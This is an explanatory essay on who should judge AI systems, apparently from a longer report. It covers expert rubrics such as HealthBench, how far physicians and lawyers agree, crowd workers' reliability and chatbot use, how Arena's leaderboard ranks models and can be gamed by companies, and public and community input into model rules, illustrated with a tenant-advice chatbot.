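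METR, for example, studied automated research and misalignment at Anthropic. These subjects could matter enormously, but a team could study them for months without learning whether the company's models give tenants the wrong deadline. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from METR and Apollo Research but left them out of their data because the reports covered subjects such as biological weapons risks, not the seven social topics. Embedding more evaluators of the same kind would therefore do little to fill the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found. The division isn't complete, since Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, has published an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health.

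A law requiring companies to look for these everyday harms would make the harms harder to ignore, but such a law can be too narrow. The Center cites research suggesting that New York City's 2021 law mandating audits of AI hiring tools was too limited in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring the largest online platforms to undergo external scrutiny every year, and interface wants a similar requirement for general-purpose AI models.

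Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the big companies that build the most advanced AI models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A small firm that builds a tenant chatbot on somebody else's model is not a large frontier developer, so the legal aid organisation can't count on an Illinois auditor to check the chatbot. The organisation could instead use its contract to give housing lawyers and tenants of its own choosing the right to test the chatbot before launch, see the vendor's error logs, and publish what they find.

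## Domain experts as judges

The main argument for letting domain experts judge AI systems is that people without training can't see some errors, and those errors are often the ones that do serious harm. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice can judge whether the answer is polite and easy to follow, but she probably won't realize that it gives the deadline for a different kind of notice. A housing lawyer would see the mistake at once, while the tenant may lose her case before she finds out.

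Most research on expert judges comes from medicine, where errors that a lay reader would miss are easy to find. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot's reply to a clinician whose patient has haemophilia and a bleeding joint. The patient's blood pressure is falling even after treatment with clotting factor. The reply recommends fluids and more clotting factor, which sounds competent to a lay reader. It is a bad answer by the physicians' criteria because it doesn't include the dose or say to call for emergency help.

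Professions have also spent decades writing standards for good work, and evaluations can borrow them. Medical reviewers, for example, use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is, and they word their conclusions to match. A treatment "probably" helps if the certainty is moderate and "may" help if it is low. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave 65 questions from recent medical reviews to four AI agents that search the literature. The most common fault was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence. It appeared in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, and in 78% of those answers the wording was too strong, an error few patients would notice. These results are early, since an AI model did the scoring and physicians were still reviewing the rubric. Where a profession has a clear written standard, a careful outsider can do part of the expert's job.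 Gumus, who works in a computer engineering department, could draft the rubric because GRADE already existed.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers often use the word "expert" without explaining it. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems that mention experts or non-experts in their titles. They found no explicit definition in 51 of them. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Where Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was mostly education, certification or profession. Experts usually labelled data or supplied facts. In just four cases, they helped decide what the system should predict or how people should use it. The search covered only titles, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field, but readers still have good reason to ask who the experts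 were when they read that experts rated a system.

OpenAI set a stricter test when it hired professionals from 44 occupations to write realistic work tasks for AI models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report that each expert needed at least four years in the occupation, with the average being 14, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts from the same occupations then graded the results. Requirements such as four years in the occupation mostly show that someone can do the job, which is not quite the same as being able to judge someone else's work.

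In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ask whether a society should settle technical questions by the widest democratic process or by the best expert advice. Wide consultation risks paralysis, while relying on experts invites popular opposition. To decide who should have a say, they separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, a command of the language that practitioners use. A housing lawyer has both, but a reporter who has covered the housing court for twenty years may have only interactional expertise. People who have the language alone are rare, according to Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, because most people learn it by doing the work.

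*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's later book, describes two more kinds of expertise that matter for judging. An architect who has never laid a tile can still recommend tiles because she knows the conventions for judging them, and a housing judge who has never represented a tenant is in a similar position. A physicist can run a telescope project by drawing on experience from another field, much as an employment lawyer does when rating eviction advice. The notes also list credentials and track record as signs of expertise, but these can exclude useful people, such as a tenant organiser who has sat through hundreds of hearings but has no credentials, or a newcomer with no track record.

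A review in American Scientist objects that the scheme does not show a juror or a patient which fields are relevant to a question, or which experts to trust. The legal aid organisation would have the same difficulty, because it could tell from the scheme that the employment lawyer's knowledge is second-hand, but not whether that knowledge is good enough.

In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) extend the word "expert" to people who know a situation from living in it. They call them "experiential experts" and reserve "domain expert" for people with professional training. In aeroplane design, for example, engineers should judge whether the structure is strong enough and passengers should judge whether the cabin is comfortable, and neither group should make the other's judgement.

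In Togo, for example, the government used mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash aid during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of anonymous data, while villagers worried about what their spouses, families and neighbours might learn. The first interviews with villagers failed because researchers asked them to imagine uses for phone data, which is a question for specialists. The villagers said much more when the researchers asked how they would feel if a spouse saw the records.

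Calling villagers or tenants experts encourages people to take their knowledge seriously, but it can blur two of the grounds for judging, competence and having a stake in the outcome. A tenant who has been through an eviction knows things a lawyer may not, but she would have a claim to be heard even without that knowledge, because she has a stake in the outcome.

### How a rubric turns expert judgement into a score

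No expert can read every answer a chatbot will give, so HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has physicians write down their standards in advance. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a health professional, and the model under test has to write the next reply. Physicians write criteria for that reply and give each one between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a good reply should contain, and negative points are for things it should not. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. A grader, usually an AI model, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is

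score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available),

and any result below zero becomes zero.

Suppose a father writes that his three-year-old swallowed some iron tablets an hour ago and seems fine. A physician might write four criteria, which three invented replies meet to different degrees:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call poison control or emergency services now | +10 | Met | Met | Not met |
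| Explains that a child can seem well soon after a dangerous dose | +6 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Asks how many tablets, and how strong | +4 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Tells him to make the child vomit | −8 | Met | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = **0.60** | 16/20 = **0.80** | −4/20, so **0** |

The real haemophilia reply also scores zero on the four criteria that Ravichandran and colleagues show. It earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for leaving out the emergency call.

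Reply A scores 0.60 despite including advice that could injure the child. A physician who thinks this advice should fail the reply outright can't express that view in the rubric, because no single penalty can exceed 10 points. By contrast, in Chen, Sun and colleagues' *GAPS* (2025), a set of questions about lung cancer, one potentially catastrophic error fails the whole answer. Gumus deducts 6 points for a made-up citation, more than the 5 points an answer can earn for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. Deciding how many good points a dangerous piece of advice should cancel requires a judgment about acceptable harm as well as medical knowledge.

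Chen and colleagues also object that handwritten rubrics are subjective, and they use software to derive criteria from clinical guidelines instead. But experts write those guidelines too, so the criteria still depend on expert judgement. Leaving the criteria entirely to AI seems to work less well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 27%. The AI-written criteria had mostly covered surface features such as format and length.

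### Lawyers scoring legal work

Experts can also judge without a rubric, by reading two answers and picking the better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a first client interview. For each task, the researchers instructed an AI model to write documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality. The lawyers scored the documents with an expert-written rubric for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others.

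In the paired comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. With the rubrics, that document got the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% by chance. The rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per judgement against 1.9. On about three-quarters of the criteria, documents of different intended quality got the same number of points.

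The experiment doesn't quite establish that lawyers recognise quality they can't put into a rubric. The "excellent" documents came from a model instructed to make them excellent, which doesn't guarantee that they were, and they were also longer. The researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer legal documents may be better, since they can cover more exceptions. The rubrics may therefore have missed real quality, or the lawyers may have partly rewarded length, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Either way, the lawyers' verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them.

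### How far experts agree

Experts who give overall verdicts disagree quite often. The lawyers chose the same quality level as most of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, although they were usually reading different versions of the documents. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement between experts. Experts ought to agree more easily on a single criterion, and HealthBench tests this on a large scale because its physicians also graded thousands of replies themselves.

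Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Each was a yes or no on whether a reply met one of the 34 consensus criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion, and 94% of these pairings had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings. Across all the verdicts, 77% were "met", and two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree only 35% of the time. These figures give a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of a little under 0.4.

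Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why the verdicts varied. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variance, which means few physicians were generally stricter or more lenient than the others. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria much more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Two physicians who are equally strict on average can still disagree about a particular reply, for instance because one thinks "see a doctor soon" is urgent enough for this patient and the other doesn't.

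However, only part of the 81.8% is disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the reply itself, so the leftover also includes differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't, on which physicians may agree completely. Based on the disagreement rate, these differences probably account for about a quarter of the leftover.

The most useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately tagged the conversation by the kind of uncertainty in it:

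| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The probability that physicians disagreed was 28% when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were therefore 2.55 times as high in the first case (0.39 versus 0.15). True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Perhaps physicians can agree that a question is unsettled and that a good reply should say so, but each imagines a different patient when the patient leaves out her age or her other symptoms.

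Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that judging within one's own specialty makes a difference, but their test was weak. The physicians are anonymous, so the researchers inferred each one's specialty from the cases they had graded, and on average the inferred specialty covered only 42% of those cases. A much smaller study, *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), suggests that specialty can matter. Three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, expressed no preference in 22, most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply when those 22 were excluded. Removing undecided cases was likely to raise agreement anyway, but the gastroenterologist evidently felt less able to judge outside the specialty.

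### When the same expert changes her mind

No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between physicians and how much from individual physicians who would answer differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

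Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found something similar with business proposals. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored the proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest differed by just one point. The number of repeated scores may have been tiny, since every reported percentage is a multiple of 12.5%.

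Rubrics also rely on experts being able to describe their own standards, and the main experiment by Lin and colleagues is some evidence that they can't always do so. The researchers tried to make an AI model reproduce each expert's scores by adjusting it with either a description of the expert's background or that description plus the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts described their criteria after they had done the scoring, so some of what they wrote may be rationalisation. Alternatively, the model, which is small by current standards, may have been unable to use the criteria.

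### Whether better-specified cases would help

One expert's verdict is therefore a shaky basis for deciding whether a system is good enough. The simplest remedy is to ask several experts and average their scores. In one of the datasets in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts rated how helpful the same 24 counselling sessions were. The reliability of a single expert was 0.53, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from the sessions and none from the raters. For the average of k experts, each with reliability r, the formula is

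reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which gives 4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53), or 0.82. The price is four times as much expert time.

Asking clearer questions is a cheaper way to reduce disagreement. Ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct (average kappa 0.61) but hardly at all on how difficult the questions were (alpha 0.21). Disagreement can almost disappear when the criteria are narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, pairs of human raters who knew the field gave the same pass or fail verdict on 99.8% of criteria.

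This supports the reply that much of the instability comes from vague cases and rubrics rather than from the experts. Borgohain and Mariathas's finding on missing context also supports it, but modestly, because the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Near-perfect agreement on narrow criteria shows that experts are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

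A better test would leave the tenant's message vague and score the chatbot's answer with a specific rubric, for example one that gives points for asking about the date on the notice before stating any deadline. The lawyers would then have a common standard, and the chatbot would still face a realistic question. If the evaluator always filled in missing facts such as the date, the test would never show whether the chatbot asks for them.

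Some disagreements between experts would remain even with detailed guidance and practice. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every point on the scales and a 90-minute joint practice session. The reliability of a single rater still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they scored. They differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over those about ADHD. Reliability can be low partly because the replies are about equally good, which leaves little real variation to detect.

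That can't explain the scores for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

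By the formula above, averaging the ratings of about nine such psychiatrists would bring the overall reliability to 0.75, which counts as excellent by a common convention. But the average would reflect a standard that neither of these two psychiatrists holds. A stricter rubric could make them agree by stating whether the reminder is required or optional, but then the rubric's author would have decided the question for them. Housing lawyers could disagree in the same way about whether every answer must tell the tenant to see a lawyer. They can explain what happens to tenants who don't see one, but the legal aid organisation is responsible for the chatbot and would still have to decide whether to require that advice.

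## Crowd workers and the general public as judges

Asking several experts instead of one makes a score steadier but multiplies the cost. Crowd workers are much cheaper, and an online platform can supply hundreds of them quickly. Supporters of crowd judgement argue that individual mistakes cancel out if enough people judge independently, so a crowd can be more reliable than its members. They also argue that more than a few specialists should judge a product meant for everyone.

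The argument about mistakes concerns competence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of crowdsourcing in language research partly to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, in which the pooled judgements of non-experts matched expert quality on a range of language tasks. The argument about specialists concerns having a stake in the outcome, and it is strongest on matters of taste.

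### How a crowd task runs

Suppose the legal aid organisation wants to know whether ordinary people can follow its chatbot's answers. It posts the task on a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk and chooses who may take part. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about American elections, used 34 Mechanical Turk workers. Each had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 95% and the platform's "Master" status. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited on Prolific and required English as a first language and at least some college education. Filters like these probably improve the work, but they also make the workers less like the public. College-educated native speakers could understand an answer that many tenants would not.

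The workers then read instructions that define the labels, usually with examples. Researchers often mix in questions with known answers to catch people who have misunderstood the task or aren't reading. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four passages on which earlier raters had agreed very closely. An attention check can be as simple as telling people to select "disagree" for the third option.

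Workers earned the equivalent of $15 an hour in the election study and $12 in the Prolific study. They usually earn the same for a task however carefully they read, so some rush. Partly for that reason, researchers have several people rate each item (three in the election study) and combine the ratings, often by majority vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each rater is right with probability p, and the raters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number n of raters, the majority is right with probability

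P = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of raters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With three raters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

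| Number of raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding raters helps if each one does better than a coin toss and hurts if each one does worse. People can easily do worse when they share a misconception. Suppose most people believe a tenant must leave by the date on an eviction notice, when the landlord still needs a court order. A large crowd would then almost certainly approve the wrong answer, and the near-unanimous vote would look reassuring.

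A crowd's majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater, even when its members are right 60% of the time on average. This can happen if they are right 90% of the time on half the questions but 30% of the time on the other half, where a common belief misleads them. A majority vote of eleven will then get nearly all of the first half right but only 8% of the second, or about 54% overall.

### A crowd's average and its majority vote

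*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) gives figures for both individual raters and their combined vote. The raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Each rater labelled 48 comments after reading a 250-word explanation and working through ten examples. All the raters were women aged 20 to 27, because Hartmann expected young women to be best at the task.

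| Raters | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who had listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other Prolific workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other workers. Hartmann suspects that many of them didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics. A platform's tick-box may be similarly unreliable for finding legal expertise. The students' lead is uncertain because there were only seven of them, the difference was not statistically significant, and two had taken a related course.

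Hartmann then took the most common answer among the 41 self-declared experts and the seven students. These 48 people were right about 70% of the time on average, but their combined vote was right 86.2% of the time. The theorem predicts an even larger gain. About a dozen people labelled each comment, and if eleven independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority should be right 92% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters made the same mistakes.

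One such mistake involved words like "everyone" and "no one", which the instructions classed as plural but many raters put in the category for nobody in particular. Hartmann concluded from their comments that the instructions were inconsistent, and revised the categories. A vote count alone would have recorded these answers as errors.

The study also shows that the cost of a crowd is hard to calculate. The self-declared experts cost $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 and calculated a cost of $93.33 per 100 usable labels, against $68.75 for the students. That comparison is unfair to the crowd, because Hartmann removed the raters who did worse than chance on the attention checks and also the less accurate half of the rest. Five of the seven students were removed too, but the $68.75 leaves out their pay. Including it raises the students' cost to about $240 per 100 usable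 labels.

### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can finish a survey quickly by pasting the questions into a chatbot. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of the 50 participants from Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 from Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

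The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot. The survey also asked for written answers, whereas many rating tasks only require clicking. The flagged participants may well have done the clicking themselves, and carelessly, since only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice reading check that chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of the others. The 83.7% figure is therefore strong evidence against trusting Mechanical Turk, but weaker evidence of how often chatbots do the rating.

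Attempts to stop crowd workers from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. When they asked Prolific workers to agree not to use AI, the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so the drop could be due to chance.

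Unusually fast completion may be a poor sign that a crowd worker used a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot-written responses, and 28 of the 44 gave unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's flagged participants tended to be slower than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although this difference was not statistically significant.

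Chatbot use especially weakens the argument from averaging. If eight of eleven raters consult the same chatbot, their eight votes are worth little more than one, and its mistakes become the majority verdict. The legal aid organisation would then be paying for human opinions of its chatbot but getting another chatbot's, so it might do better to use an AI model openly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 165 crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers and found that they agreed with human coders less than language models did.

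### Turning public votes into a ranking

Millions of people also judge AI models for free. On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and it counts only votes cast before the names appear. Sacra, an investor research site, puts the total at 82 million votes by June 2026, when Arena had 10 million visitors a month.

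A simple win rate would flatter a model that had mostly faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a score R. On the scale Arena uses, which comes from chess, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1, which means a gap of about 70 points between their scores. The formula multiplies the odds, so A should beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

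The scores at the top are very close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for 16–22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader to the runner-up 51% of the time. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, but with 1,488 points it would still win 44% of votes against the leader.

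Arena's voters are self-selected and can vote as often as they like, so they aren't a random sample of the public. Giving each model a single score also assumes that one ranking holds for everyone. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) divided an earlier set of Arena votes by language family. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but 52nd in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

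In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tried to gather a more representative group of voters. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from set groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and required at least three exchanges before a vote. Rankings differed most by age. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to this kind of participant, so they have an interest in showing that volunteers are not enough. But they have released their data, and their criticism of self-selected voters is hard to dispute.

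Participants in one study called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most of the models may have behaved equally well, or an ordinary chat may give people little basis for judging safety. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar arena backed by the French government, warns that users may respond to presentation as well as substance.

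### How companies could influence the ranking

AI companies also test unreleased models on Arena. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit". Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had been testing many versions privately and could withhold all but the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Each score depends partly on luck with voters, so the best of 27 is likely to overstate that version's quality. The programmer Simon Willison also noted that the version of Llama 4 that had done so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

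Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. A company can use this data to train a model on what Arena's voters like. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

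Arena replied that every company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the training experiment did not show a gain with human voters. It also put the advantage from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage shrank as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to less than 52%, but the gap between first and second place in November 2026 was smaller than 11 points.

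*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change the top of Arena's ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in simulations that dishonest voters could shift the ranking. The researchers also helped Arena develop defences.

Arena has since changed some of its rules and become more open about its methods. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, promises a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared without notice. If a company tested a model before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But companies may still test several unreleased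 versions, withdraw any of them and receive the conversation data, so they can pick their best version in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three versions at a time.

Arena is also now a large business. In January 2026, the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation (LMArena, 2026). It earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, which lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use them. There is no sign that paying improves a model's rank, but Arena, like other paid evaluators, has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it judges.

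### Asking the public to help write the rules

Some companies have asked the public how a model should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers including several from Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had suggested and voted on. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

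OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for differences between the two sets of rankings.

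People agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the 80% depends on how the AI model interprets the Model Spec, which leaves a lot of room for different readings. The model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

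Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI adopted some of them, as clearer wording and as changes to the Model Spec's principles, and deferred others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recounts that OpenAI rejected proposals on custom political content and erotica because of the risks. One of OpenAI's reasons was that participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. This objection is fair, but OpenAI had designed the exercise that way. If participants had discussed those risks before ranking the answers, they might have agreed with the company or accepted the risks.

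*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored such public input without meaningfully adopting it. That seems slightly harsh on OpenAI, which did change its rules, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public instead take part continually in developing a model's principles. OpenAI could have moved in that direction fairly easily by showing its final proposals to the 1,000 participants and asking whether they reflected what people had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this.

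## Affected communities as judges and co-designers

In OpenAI's exercise, members of the public gave their opinions but the company made the decisions. People who want affected communities to have more influence give three reasons. Members may know things that other judges don't, they may have a right to a say in what happens to them, and they may notice harms that nobody else has thought to test for. These reasons lead to different roles. The legal aid organisation can learn what a tenant knows by interviewing her, but if she has a right to a say, she should have some power over the decision even if the housing lawyer knows everything she does.

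### What people learn by living with a problem

The first reason comes from standpoint theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces it to feminist scholars who wanted scientific enquiry to begin from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work. Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that research has to start from marginalised lives to achieve what she calls "strong objectivity". The idea is that researchers from similar backgrounds share assumptions that they never notice but someone outside the group can see more easily.

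In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) uses the term "inversion thesis" for standpoint theory's central claim that people whom society marginalises may know some things better than more privileged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. For example, a housing lawyer mostly meets tenants who seek help, whereas other tenants know why they and their neighbours do not.

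Tilton (2024), in *Woke Excuses for Ignorance*, calls it implausible that marginalised people automatically know more, and points out that standpoint theorists don't claim this. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, describe two common criticisms of the theory, that it treats all members of an oppressed group as alike and that it overstates their advantage. Wylie answers in *Feminist Philosophy of Science Standpoint Matters* that social position affects only some kinds of knowledge, and only sometimes. That claim is much easier to defend, but it means an evaluator has to find out what a group knows about each problem.

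The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows the value and limits of what affected people know from experience. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recounts that residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water within a month of the city's switch to river water in 2014. The state's environment department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a doctored report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents could tell that something was wrong, but they couldn't measure lead without a laboratory. They persuaded scientists who had laboratories to help, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and proved the report false. Similarly, a tenant might discover that the court won't accept the form her chatbot recommended, but need a lawyer to work out which rule the chatbot got wrong.

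### A right to a say

The second reason is that affected communities have a stake in the outcome. Political theorists call the idea behind this the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes its basic intuition as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life.

It is hard to decide who counts as affected. A tenant chatbot affects tenants and landlords, but also tenants' children, court clerks and the taxpayers who fund the courts. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would include everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this would ideally give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original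 purpose, which was to determine who belongs in the group that decides.

Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake in a question will vote at random and make no difference to the result. This argument is more convincing for a large electorate than for a small panel. Suppose five tenants split 3 to 2 on whether the chatbot should mention withholding rent, and four people with no stake join them and vote at random. The tenants' majority will lose about 31% of the time.

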